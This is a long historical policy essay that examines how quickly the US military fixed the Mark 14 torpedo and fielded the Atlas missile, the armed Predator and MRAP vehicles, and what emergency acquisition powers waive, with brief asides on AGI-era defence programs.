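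Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took over the Southwest Pacific submarines in mid-1942. By then Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success. On June 20 Lockwood's crews hung a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Australia, and fired Mark 14s into it from 850 yards. The torpedoes ran ten or eleven feet too deep. The Bureau had not specifically approved the test, and the Naval Submarine League describes it as a risk to Lockwood's career. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Bureau and Newport criticized his method until Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On August 1 the fleet received official notice of a ten-foot depth error.

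Then early explosions became more common. Submariners estimated that they happened in about 10 percent of shots, while the Bureau, after analyzing combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 percent. On April 9, 1943, *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier.

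Captains asked to switch off the magnetic exploder, and their superiors refused. According to NavWeaps, some captains waited until they were out of sight of land and disabled it anyway. Cox adds that they then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes on each. Disabling the exploder probably helped those crews, but it made the evidence less reliable, because hits made with the exploder off could be mistaken for hits made with it on.

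Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, collected his captains' reports along with decoded Japanese messages describing premature explosions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, agreed to deactivate the exploder. Cox dates the order to June 24, 1943, and *Torpedoes* to July 24. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's early development, now commanded the Southwest Pacific submarines, which kept using it until the spring of 1944. Christie was not satisfied with it either, but he feared the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war if everyone switched it off.

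On July 24, 1943, *Tinosa* immobilized a huge Japanese oil tanker with its first two salvos and kept firing. The crew fired fifteen torpedoes in all and claimed twelve hits, but none exploded after the second salvo. The captain saved one torpedo and brought it back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found it in good condition.

Lockwood's force fired more torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates until it found that the pin was jamming. It then made a lighter pin that worked. The Bureau was testing in Chesapeake Bay at the same time and reached the same diagnosis. It combined the lighter pin with a stronger spring. It had recommended a stronger spring before the end of 1942 but was too busy with the other faults to see how serious the duds were.

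NavWeaps dates the repair to September 1943, and *Damn the torpedoes*, a Montana State University thesis that draws on patrol reports, dates it to October. The official history describes torpedo performance as almost uniformly good only by January 1944. The delay after *Sargo*'s misses was therefore between 21 months and two years. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) also gives 21 months, which divide roughly as follows.

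| Fault | Start and end of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | *Sargo*'s misses to the official notice of August 1942 | 7 months |
| Magnetic exploder | Official notice to Nimitz's order of June 1943 | 11 months |
| Contact exploder | Nimitz's order to the repair of September 1943 | 3 months |

Physical work took up very little of this time. One day of firing into a net exposed the depth error, but the test came almost six months after *Sargo*'s attack, and official acceptance took another six weeks. Repairing the contact exploder took about two months once *Tinosa*'s attack had made the problem impossible to ignore. Part of the delay arose because the faults masked one another, and combat could not clearly reveal the third until crews had removed the first two. But the Navy could have tested for the third fault at any time by firing a live torpedo at a cliff.

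### The office that judged the evidence

The Bureau had designed the torpedo and chosen the tests, and it also decided whether complaints about the torpedo were valid, so accepting a complaint meant admitting its own mistakes. Matthews considers the insularity of the Bureau's torpedo program the biggest impediment. Few officers outside the Bureau were ready to argue with it. One submarine commander, quoted by Defense Media Network, described officers "conditioned to believe the bureau's word was infallible in matters of ordnance".

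The Bureau could ask captains to justify their misses, even though a crisis is supposed to make officials justify delay. By one estimate, in The Strategy Bridge's *Fire One, Fire Ten*, about 30 percent of submarine commanders lost their posts in the first year of the war. Cox thinks some deserved to, but others had been sent out with torpedoes that did not work. Six decades later, Marines who asked for mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq also struggled to get a hearing.

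Some evidence from the fleet supported the Bureau, so obstinacy does not fully explain its resistance. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots, and over 600 hits. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10 percent, using the same equipment in the same waters. An engineer in Washington could reasonably suspect the captains rather than the torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* goes further and argues that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling, citing much-improved exploders. But the manuals it relies on date from October 1944 and later, a year or more after Lockwood's repair. They show that the Bureau could build a better exploder, but they don't show whether it listened to captains in 1942.

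Lack of money was part of the problem before the war. A torpedo cost about $160,000 in 2017 prices, and Cox writes that the Navy never tested a production model against a real target. *A New Perspective* counts just two live tests of the magnetic exploder, both in 1926. One sank an old submarine and the other failed. Yet the exploder project suffered less from budget cuts than other underwater weapons did. Secrecy did at least as much harm. The fleet did not know the exploder existed until 1941, so for fifteen years the people who would have to use it could not criticize it. In 1939 the Bureau let an outside physicist visit Newport, and he and his assistants found four causes of premature explosions in about a week. He also warned that the engineers were not using proper tests, but the corrections that followed were inadequate.

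In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, wrote to Newport that even on peacetime funds much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed a test under conditions as close as possible to battle. The Bureau thus added, during the war, a testing rule of the kind that an emergency override would now waive.

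Advanced AI might have helped by comparing thousands of patrol reports or noticing that Newport's nets and its recorder disagreed. But the patrol reports were partly false, and Newport's own staff had seen the disagreement and drawn the wrong conclusion. Somebody would still have had to fire real torpedoes into a net, and an official would have had to be willing to believe the result. King had the authority to overrule the Bureau from early in the war, but he used it on the depth problem only after Lockwood gave him a measurement.

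The Bureau had more success when it gave work to outsiders. It had pursued an electric torpedo on and off since 1915 without putting one into service. In March 1942 it asked Westinghouse to copy a captured German model, and the first copies, designated the Mark 18, reached the fleet 14 months later. Submariners were slow to trust the new torpedo, partly because its battery gave off explosive hydrogen. It became the most-used submarine torpedo only around the end of 1944, more than a year and a half after it arrived.

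### Posen and Rosen on what makes militaries change

Political scientists disagree about whether war and outside pressure make armed forces innovate. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Barry Posen argues that militaries left to themselves tend to resist change, and that the threat of defeat leads civilian leaders to force it. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* summarizes his view as top-down innovation driven largely by civilians.

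Stephen Rosen disagrees in *Winning the Next War*. He thinks civilians can speed up a change already under way inside a service but can rarely create one, because they do not control which officers get promoted. Major innovation therefore happens mostly in peacetime, when senior officers have years to build careers for people who practice the new way of fighting. In wartime, a military has to work out what success means, collect information about it, and then act before the war is decided. The British Army in the First World War, for example, could not see the strategic value of the tank until it began measuring success by manpower saved.

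The torpedo case partly supports Posen. The Bureau gave way on depth after pressure from Admiral King, and Admiral Nimitz had to settle the argument over the magnetic exploder. But both men were naval officers, whereas Posen expects civilians to intervene. The Bureau was also still defending the Mark 14 in the first half of 1942, when Japan was overrunning Southeast Asia and the threat of defeat was greatest.

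Rosen's account fits better, especially on measurement. Newport trusted a faulty recorder, and the fleet counted hits that captains thought they had seen through a periscope, often at night. Time also mattered, because the 21 months were nearly half of America's war with Japan, and the country had time to recover only because the war was long. In 1944, with working torpedoes, more submarines and shorter journeys to their patrol areas, the Pacific force sank more than 600 ships.

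If anything, the Navy did worse than Rosen's theory predicts. He distinguishes innovation, which changes how a force fights, from reform, which makes it better at what it already does. Repairing a torpedo is reform, which should be easier because failures in combat show what needs fixing. The submarine force's innovation was to switch from supporting the battleships to hunting merchant ships. Rosen credits this largely to the Navy replacing cautious captains with younger, more aggressive ones. But the Navy chose captains partly by their results, which were an unreliable measure because the torpedoes were faulty.

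*Military Adaptation in War* (Murray 2009) repeats a hypothesis that Williamson Murray developed with Barry Watts, that military forces careless with evidence in peacetime may stay careless in war. Murray's example is the Royal Air Force, which failed before the war and early in it to face how badly its bombers located their targets. The torpedo station at Newport is an equally good example.

Wartime change can succeed, as it did in one case Rosen describes from the air war over Germany. American bombers were suffering heavy losses because their fighter escorts could not fly far enough to protect them. Drop tanks, extra fuel tanks that the pilot can jettison, gave the escorts the range. Rosen attributes this success more to desperation than to careful learning. It also depended on the Germans redeploying their fighters in a way that happened to make the idea workable, and he concludes that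 the American air commander, Henry Arnold, "got lucky". Desperation may have worked better here because every headquarters could count the lost bombers, which made the failure hard to explain away.

Even willing leaders could not always speed things up. In April 1943 Lockwood visited a San Diego laboratory that was developing a sonar able to detect mines without giving the submarine away. *Wartime Innovation and Learning* (Hoffman, 2021) recounts that he secured the backing of both Nimitz and King and attended many of the trials himself. Faulty vacuum tubes kept causing failures, and it was June 1945, 26 months after Lockwood first saw the sonar, before nine submarines used it to enter the mined Sea of Japan. Immature equipment caused much more of the delay than disbelief did.

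Rosen's cases all predate digital networks. In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues that Rosen described limits on how fast an industrial-era military could change, and that instant battlefield feedback has since removed them. That may be true where the people who receive the feedback are free to act on it. The Bureau of Ordnance received complaints from the Pacific within weeks, but it spent the next several months disputing them.

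## The Atlas missile and the armed Predator: work given to separate organisations

The Bureau of Ordnance kept control of the torpedo throughout, so anyone who wanted it fixed had to persuade the office that had made the mistake. A government can avoid this problem by giving urgent work to a separate organization with its own staff, money and access to top leaders, while the ordinary offices carry on as before. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb this way. The US Air Force used the same method in the 1950s for the Atlas, its first intercontinental ballistic missile, and around 2000 to arm the Predator drone. Both organizations delivered a working weapon quickly, though much work remained on the Predator after that.

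### From 42 approvals to ten

Convair, an aircraft maker, began studying long-range rockets for the military in 1946 and won a contract to develop the Atlas in 1951. The project moved slowly. The Air Force's research command wanted to start full-scale development, but the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, wanted more research first and refused to commit the money. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, the two argued for two years and compromised in 1953 on a plan to have an operational missile by 1965.

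That October the Air Force asked eleven experts under the mathematician John von Neumann to review its strategic missiles. The panel, nicknamed the Teapot Committee, reported in February 1954. According to GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), the committee thought the Atlas could begin operating between 1960 and 1962 if it had proper direction and support. It recommended a special organization to run the program.

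The committee was optimistic because of a breakthrough in warhead design. A hydrogen bomb could now be light enough for a much smaller missile, and so powerful that it did not have to land close to its target. The committee was therefore willing to relax the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to about three miles and cut the missile's weight from 450,000 pounds to 240,000. An Air Force unit history, the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1*, adds that the designers could then use three engines instead of five.

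In July 1954 the Air Force set up the Western Development Division in Inglewood, California, under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever and gave him authority over all aspects of the Atlas program. He brought in a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to provide technical direction because, according to a document from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, neither industry nor the Air Force had enough people competent to manage the work.

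Schriever's division still needed approvals from elsewhere, and ballistic missile programs had to pass 42 levels of review. In September 1955 President Eisenhower and the National Security Council gave the Atlas the highest priority in research and development. Only the president could change that ranking, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. In November Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved a plan to simplify the paperwork, written by a committee under Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official. The Gillette procedures cut the 42 levels of review to ten. Schriever sat on the committee and, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, was a driving force in creating it.

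After that, the division and the contracting office that supported it had unusual authority over budgets, procurement, factories and construction. They answered to a new committee chaired by the Secretary of the Air Force and skipped most of the routine reviews in between. But Schriever's division had existed for sixteen months before it got these powers, and until then it had still needed other offices' approvals despite being a separate organisation.

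### Building before the tests were finished

Schriever's division relied on concurrency, which means developing a weapon, producing it and building its bases at the same time. The Air Force froze the missile's requirements early so that everyone could work to them. Concurrency can save years if the design is roughly right, but if a test exposes a fault, the factory may already have built a batch of missiles with that fault.

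The first Atlas flew in June 1957. Its engines lost thrust after about 24 seconds, and it looped through its own trail of fire before a safety officer destroyed it. A second failed in September. The third flight, in December, was completely successful, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*. Twenty-one months later, in September 1959, the Air Force declared that the Atlas had reached initial operational capability.

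Some of the early failures came from the turbopumps, which feed propellant to the engines. GAO blames them for eight failed flights across the Air Force and Army missile programs. The Army's Jupiter missile had the same pump gearbox as the Atlas. In February 1958 the Army stopped flying the Jupiter until it had modified the pumps. Test flights resumed in May, and the next ten had no more pump failures.

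The Air Force continued its test flights. It had crews make what repairs they could at the launch site and ordered better bearing parts for new engines, but it did not return finished engines to the factory because it expected this to delay the tests. In August 1958 a pump failure destroyed a Thor, the Air Force's shorter-range missile, which was meant to launch the first probe to the moon. An Atlas failed for the same reason in September. The Air Force then recalled the engines. Refitting them took about a month, and the pump failures stopped.

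GAO argued that the Air Force could have avoided both failures. The officials running the program had thought it wrong to suspend flights without strong evidence that many would fail, which was reasonable when the purpose was speed. But they seem to have treated every repair as a delay, even though the August and September missiles could have gone back to the factory in May without holding anything up.

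The Thor program took a bigger risk. The Air Force began trying to fly the missile 16 months before it tested an assembled one on the ground, partly because it had moved the flights forward and partly because the ground-test stands were ten months late after a long negotiation over whether the Air Force or the contractor would pay for them. The Army tested every Jupiter on the ground first and had better results in flight. Even so, the first Thors went to Britain in September 1958, while the Jupiter was still waiting to go to allied countries at the end of 1960. Diplomacy may explain some of that difference.

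According to a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the program's foremost accomplishment was probably that "concurrency worked". Johnson's assessment in an Air Force history is more mixed, because bypassing the red tape also removed some necessary checks and led to a series of test failures and cost overruns.

### How much the organization contributed

The Atlas became operational five years and two months after Schriever's division opened, slightly ahead of the Teapot Committee's forecast and more than five years ahead of the 1953 plan. That is less than half the eleven-year average for recent major programs reviewed by GAO. But the comparison understates the Atlas's development time, because Convair had already worked under its development contract for three years when the division opened.

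The separate organization was only part of the reason the Atlas was ready so soon. In February 1954 the research institute RAND estimated that, with enough money, a simpler design with looser requirements could bring the missile forward by at least five years and make it operational by 1960 or earlier, which is what happened. The lighter warhead made the simpler design possible, and Schriever's organization probably kept reviewers and budget officials from using up the time saved.

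The Titan, a second intercontinental missile that the Air Force developed as insurance against the Atlas failing, suggests what could have happened otherwise. In March 1959 Schriever's former division recommended a fuel that could be stored in the missile, cutting the time needed to launch from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. This was a large improvement, since Soviet missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. The change would cost about $163 million, and headquarters did not approve it until November. The planned date for the first squadron slipped by five months. Officials told GAO informally that the main obstacle was money, which the division could not provide for itself.

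Developing the missiles quickly was expensive. By May 1960 the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to its ballistic missiles, including the Atlas, and was spending about $2 billion a year. GAO called the effort the largest single military program the United States had ever undertaken. Some of the money went to duplication. In 1957 a committee could not decide between the Thor and the Jupiter, and after the Soviet Union demonstrated its missiles that autumn, the Secretary of Defense ordered both into production.

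The first operational Atlases also stood above ground, exposed to attack. The Air Force had a missile it could launch at the Soviet Union, but it still had to build protected bases to help the force survive a first strike.

### Arming the Predator

The Predator was smaller, cheaper and less promising than the Atlas. It weighed less than an economy car, had a top speed of 120 knots, and carried only cameras for its first few years. In 1998 the Air Force put Big Safari in charge of improving it. This office had been modifying aircraft for special and often secret purposes since the 1950s. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes it as largely exempt from the usual requirements analyses, risk studies and milestone reviews. Its staff aimed for an "80 percent solution" and tried to deliver it fast.

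They got a chance in April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo. Predators could find Serbian vehicles beneath the clouds, but controllers watching the video struggled to describe the targets to pilots. The Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to add a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. The team found a suitable one on Navy helicopters and tested it on a Predator a day before the deadline. The landing gear then collapsed and damaged the laser. The first deployment still took just 38 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth*.

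After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predators, took the lasers off and put them in storage because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser, took over the command in early 2000 and was furious when he found out. Big Safari, which could produce a new capability in weeks, could not make the command keep it.

That June, Jumper told Big Safari to plan for arming the Predator with the Hellfire, an Army antitank missile. The Army already had thousands of Hellfires, while the alternatives, a small bomb and a miniature cruise missile, were at least six years from production. Big Safari's team offered a nine-month plan and a riskier three-month plan, and in July Jumper ordered both. He left the meeting to telephone his superiors and came back with $3 million.

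Big Safari could skip Air Force procedure, but it still had to follow the law. Congress had to approve the new project, and a legal ruling stopped physical work for ten days. Pentagon reviewers also had to decide whether an armed drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile. If it did, a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union would have halted the project. Until the reviewers decided, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off, set them on sawhorses and ran wires from the missile to the fuselage.

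They ran out of permitted work on October 17 and did not get a favorable ruling until December 22. The two legal delays took up about eleven weeks of the six months between Jumper's order in July and the first test launch.

In January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a mountaintop in California and fired an unarmed Hellfire that hit a tank three miles away. In February a Predator fired a live missile in flight for the first time and hit the target again. That spring the CIA, which wanted to use the drone against the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden, paid for an adobe building like one at his compound. A Hellfire fired at it went through the wall and into the ground, and anyone inside who was not very close to the explosion would probably have survived.

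The team therefore began work on a warhead that would scatter more fragments. Unlike the Navy's torpedo engineers, it had tested the weapon against something like the real target before the war. Big Safari skipped reviews but kept tests that could show the weapon did not work.

### Who would pay and who would fire

Unarmed Predators had already flown over Afghanistan in September 2000 and twice filmed a tall man in white whom analysts believed to be bin Laden. No submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles at him. An armed drone could have attacked as soon as it found him, but the CIA and the Pentagon could not agree on how to run one.

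The 9/11 Commission (2004) reports that each Predator cost about $3 million and that the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, thought the CIA should pay for any it lost. The CIA disagreed. Its director, George Tenet, also wanted to know who would give the order to fire and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing it. Two of his senior colleagues said either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them neither they nor he had the authority.

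In July 2001 the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, ordered the agencies to agree on the costs by August 1 and have armed Predators ready by September 1. This failed, and his superior, Condoleezza Rice, had to intervene. On September 4 the president's senior advisers were still discussing whether the CIA or the military should fire. Rice thought the armed Predator might be useful the following spring.

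The commission concluded that these debates had little effect on when the Predator was ready, because the engineers were still working on its technical problems. Jumper told the commission he would be "shocked" to find anything since the 1980s that had gone faster. This supports the case for a separate organization, which can keep building while its superiors argue. But if the engineers had finished in July, the argument might have left the agencies with a working weapon that nobody had clear authority to use.

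Within three days of the September 11 attacks, a team led by Big Safari was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, and a crew was soon flying them over Afghanistan from a ground station in the CIA's parking lot in Virginia. On October 7, the first night of the war, the crew followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, to a compound and fired a Hellfire at it. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, probably his bodyguards. The strike came less than 16 months after Jumper chose the missile.

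The crisis could speed up the deployment because most of the engineering was already done, but it did much less to settle who was in charge. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* describes two senior officers in the air campaign, Wald and Deptula, watching the missile land without knowing who had ordered the shot. Wald was so angry that he threatened to call off the night's bombing. General Tommy Franks commanded the war and, according to Whittle, ordered the strike himself. He complained that his headquarters, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA had all been involved.

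### From one crew to a whole service

The armed Predator was a niche weapon in October 2001. The Air Force took several more years to build a force around it.

| Date | What happened | Time since Jumper chose the Hellfire |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | First live missile fired in flight | 8 months |
| October 2001 | First shot in combat | Under 16 months |
| March 2005 | Air Force declares initial operational capability | 4 years 8 months |
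| April 2008 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates complains of shortages | 7 years 10 months |
| 2009 | Air Force plans to train more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots | About 9 years |
| March 2011 | Air Force receives its 268th and last Predator | 10 years 8 months |

The 2005 date makes the Air Force look slower than it was, since Predators had already been used in combat for more than three years. Gates's complaint is better evidence of the lag. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted many more drones to watch for insurgents planting roadside bombs. On April 21, 2008, Gates told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war had been "like pulling teeth", and he blamed people stuck in old ways of doing business. He said the military had doubled the capability in recent months but that this was "still not good enough" (Associated Press, *Pentagon chief says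 Air Force should do more*, 2008).

Gates set up a task force to find more improvements. A few days later, FlightGlobal reported, he said he had meant the bureaucracy of all three services, not just the Air Force. The Air Force expanded its drone patrols after the speech, and by 2009 it was planning the change in pilot training. This was a bigger step than any purchase, because pilots had long built their careers in crewed aircraft.

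Whittle presents the Predator as an Air Force success, in a paper published by an institute that the Air Force Association founded. Gates's account is less flattering, but the two are compatible, because Big Safari and a few generals moved very quickly while the rest of the service did not. Some doubts about the drone were also reasonable. In a 2001 report, the Pentagon's testing office judged the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable, and by 2011 more than 90 had crashed or been retired.

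Much of the difference depends on how many people had to change what they did. The first armed Predators needed only a few borrowed crews, some contractors and three aircraft, but a fleet needed squadrons, technical manuals, a supply chain, trained pilots and an agreed way to allocate drones among commanders. The Atlas was a far bigger project but easier in this respect. Its crews served in Strategic Air Command, which already planned to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, so the missile gave the command a new way to do its existing job.

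A smaller Big Safari project spread more easily. In December 2001 Christopher Manuel, a Special Forces soldier about to leave for Afghanistan, came to the office and asked whether troops on the ground could see the Predator's video. Within weeks he was testing a receiver the size of a shoebox. He wanted any soldier to be able to learn to use it in about 15 minutes. He took the prototype to Afghanistan in February, and on one raid it helped him stop troops from firing at women and children. The drone's maker eventually supplied 147 receivers, and thousands of later versions were in use by 2011. The device was cheap, needed little training and threatened nobody's job, so its spread fits Horowitz's theory.

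### Whether the method scales

A separate organization works quickly partly because it is an exception. Jumper could get $3 million with one telephone call, and the Air Force chief of staff could ask the Navy for four of its laser turrets. If 50 programs could do the same, they would compete for the same money, pilots and spare parts, and somebody would have to choose among them. The Secretary of the Air Force could chair a committee on ballistic missiles, but he could not have given every program that much attention.

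Big Safari was small. Its contracting system supports at most about 24 projects and 50 aircraft at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Air Force bought more than five times that many Predators. As the fleet grew, the Air Force announced in 2005 that a new office would take over the Predator and follow the ordinary acquisition rules. The change had a practical reason, since someone had to manage spare parts and training for hundreds of aircraft, and that was not Big Safari's job.

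When Schriever took charge of the Air Force's research and development command, he extended the Inglewood model to all major weapons. Johnson finds that in the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took over the same procedures, which had freed one program from headquarters, and used them to centralize control and supervise the other programs from headquarters.

A state with AGI could still use a separate organization for something like a cyber weapon, which needs few users. An AGI might also do enough staff work for leaders to oversee many more special programs. It would help less if those programs all needed the same pilots or factory. The Atlas was in effect a new force built beside the old one, and it took five years and a president's backing even with a single type of weapon. The Pentagon's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would face a similar choice between staying small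 and taking on the work of a whole service.

The missile programs also escaped some outside oversight. When GAO audited them, the Air Force withheld records the auditors were legally entitled to see, including officials' own reviews of delays and problems. The Air Force called the information "privileged", without claiming that military secrecy required withholding it, and complained that the auditors were judging technical matters outside their competence. GAO knew that the Atlas and Titan had missed many of their goals, but it could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the causes.

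The missile program employed thousands of engineers and built bases that anyone could see. A small team using AGI to write software would be much easier to hide, from Congress as well as from a foreign enemy. Big Safari's experience suggests that an organization can accept some outside checks and still move fast. It lost about eleven weeks waiting for Congress and the treaty reviewers, but had an armed Predator in combat less than 16 months after it started.

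## Mine-resistant vehicles, 2005 to 2009: what emergency powers can skip

The Atlas and the armed Predator avoided the usual reviews because separate organizations ran those programs. An emergency can also speed up a program inside the ordinary acquisition system by giving it priority over others. The clearest modern American case is the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, an armored truck that the Pentagon bought for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Manufacturers delivered 64 MRAPs in May 2007, the month Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and 1,189 that December. But Marines had asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, 27 months before Gates's decision.

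### The request

Improvised bombs, many of them buried in roads, caused about 75 percent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). In February 2005, Marine commanders made an urgent request for 1,169 armored vehicles. Other Marine commanders had described similar needs as early as January 2004.

The Marine Corps answered with a vehicle it already had, the Humvee, fitted with extra armor. The Humvee has a flat bottom, so it remained vulnerable to bombs buried underneath. An MRAP sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides. Insurgents responded to the armored Humvees by making bigger bombs. For another 18 months, commanders kept asking for something stronger.

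GAO does not explain why the Marine Corps preferred the Humvee. It was available and mechanics knew how to repair it, which is likely one reason. Money may have been another. The services wanted to develop a replacement for the Humvee, and GAO later warned that the cost of MRAPs could leave less money for that program. A planner thinking about the next twenty years also had some reason to avoid a large order of heavy trucks suited to one kind of war.

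The Marine Corps accepted that its troops needed protection but chose a weaker remedy, whereas the Navy's torpedo office had denied that its weapon was faulty. An urgent-need procedure gets a request to the right official quickly, but that official can still make a bad decision.

Michael Sullivan's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), GAO testimony to Congress, puts the time from the request to initial operational capability at about 33 months. That is a quarter of the eleven-year average for recent major programs. Most of those 33 months passed before the Marine Corps signed a contract.

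| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request to first contract | February 2005 to November 2006 | 21 months |
| First contract to first deliveries | November 2006 to February 2007 | 3 months |
| First deliveries to initial operational capability | February to October 2007 | 8 months |

### What changed in May 2007

By the time Gates intervened, the Marine Corps had already signed contracts with nine firms, each for up to 4,100 vehicles a year, and had begun blowing up sample vehicles to see which ones protected their crews. Gates gave the program priority and set up a task force, under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, that reported to him regularly.

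| Month | Vehicles delivered |
|---|---|
| May 2007 | 64 |
| July 2007 | 161 |
| September 2007 | 314 |
| November 2007 | 842 |
| December 2007 | 1,189 |
| February 2008 | 1,428 |
| May 2008 | 1,082 |

Monthly output rose more than eighteenfold in seven months. By July 2008, fourteen months after Gates's decision, units had about 6,600 of the vehicles. A year later manufacturers had built 16,204, and 13,848 had reached units in the two war zones. Congress had provided about $22.7 billion to buy them, or roughly $1.4 million for each vehicle built.

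Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because new production lines usually start slowly. But nobody would have needed such a high rate to fill the original request for 1,169 vehicles. By 2008 the approved requirement was 15,838, including 12,000 for the Army.

The Pentagon gave MRAP contracts a DX rating, its highest priority, which required suppliers to fill those orders before orders without the rating. The Secretary of the Army waived a rule that armor plate had to come from American or Canadian mills. The Pentagon also paid to expand production of steel and tires, which it expected to run short. Some manufacturers bought steel and parts with their own money before they had orders.

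The Pentagon kept most of its normal process, at least on paper. The Navy's acquisition chief ordered the program to move as fast as possible without omitting any mandatory step. The program saved time by doing the steps at the same time, as the Atlas program had. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended.

The first phase of testing mainly covered whether a vehicle protected its crew from a blast, which mattered most. Later phases added radios, stronger bombs and 12,000 miles of driving. The Pentagon could therefore start buying after the first phase and discover lesser faults later.

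Testing found problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. Two firms delivered more than 100 vehicles that met the terms of their contracts but performed too badly in testing to go to war. Correcting a design could mean refitting thousands of trucks already in use. The Army's evaluators eventually rated all the models effective and suitable with limitations, including their size, weight and the areas around them that their guns could not cover.

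### Fitting the radios

The trucks left the factory without radios, navigation screens or the jammers that stop bombs from going off. The government integrated this equipment itself, mostly at a Navy center in Charleston, South Carolina. GAO's unusually detailed account shows what integration involves even when every component already exists.

The Army and the Marine Corps used different radios, and the trucks came in several sizes from five main manufacturers, so the center ended up with 27 major equipment layouts. Workers had to test where each antenna went, because one device could interfere with another, and they had to change the wiring. In one manufacturer's trucks the radio rack faced the wrong way, so they took it apart, turned it 90 degrees and put it back.

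Each of the first ten trucks waited almost 14 days for its turn and then took 14 days to finish. A year later, in the first week of March 2008, the center processed 276 trucks. They took under ten days each on average, with less than two days spent on installation. The center had trained workers to handle several models, and the program office had asked manufacturers to deliver weekly because many trucks had been arriving together at the end of the month. In April 2008 the center finished 1,157 trucks.

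The Charleston center already had an experienced workforce, and it got faster without emergency powers, by repeating the job and removing causes of delay one at a time. The Pentagon also benefited from having many similar trucks, because a fix worked out on one could be used on hundreds more.

Maintenance was harder to speed up. The original contracts supplied one company technician for every ten vehicles. At that rate a fleet of 15,838 would have needed almost 1,600 technicians, and the Pentagon decided to hand the work to military mechanics. Buying from five firms at once had sped up production, but it complicated repairs because each firm's design had its own parts and procedures. The program set up a central school to train mechanics on several models, but GAO expected the benefit to spread slowly.

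### What each emergency power waives

American law offers several ways to buy military equipment quickly. Each removes a particular obstacle.

Urgent operational need procedures, the route Fire Scout took in 2011, shorten only the first stage, in which the military decides what it requires. They cover gaps that could cost lives or cause a mission to fail. Under the Pentagon's current rules, the goal is to deliver a solution within two years. The procedures do not exempt anyone from a statute. The Marines' urgent request in 2005 still took 21 months to lead to a contract.

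Rapid acquisition authority goes further. If the Secretary of Defense certifies in writing that troops urgently need a piece of equipment, he can set aside laws and rules on requirements, testing and the choice of supplier. Congress expanded this power in 2004 to cover shortcomings that had already led to deaths in combat, but limited purchases under it to $100 million a year, less than half of one percent of what the MRAPs would cost. Congress has since raised the limit, but the power still suits buying a few hundred jammers better than buying a whole fleet of vehicles.

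An other transaction agreement, the kind of contract OpenBrain gets in *AI 2027*, avoids most procurement rules. The Pentagon can use one for research and prototypes. If firms competed for the prototype work and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without a new competition. These agreements suit software companies that have never sold to the military and do not want to build a government accounting department. The product still has to get through security approval, and the military still has to find the money.

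Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make or change contracts without regard to other laws on government contracting when this would help national defense. It applies only during a declared national emergency, but at least one has been in force for decades. Agencies have used the law mainly to keep an essential supplier in business or to promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. An AI company worried about liability for a military accident might ask for such a promise.

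Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act move the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, but they don't waive procurement rules. A DX rating outranks the more common DO rating, which outranks unrated orders. DX programs compete with each other on equal terms, so the method works for only a few programs at a time. Even with a DX rating, the MRAP program missed its target in January 2008 when two manufacturers ran short of parts.

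The Act also allows the government to pay companies to expand production. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The plan in *AI 2027* to take data centers from trailing companies would therefore have to rely on some other part of the Act or on a new law.

### Money, other laws and people

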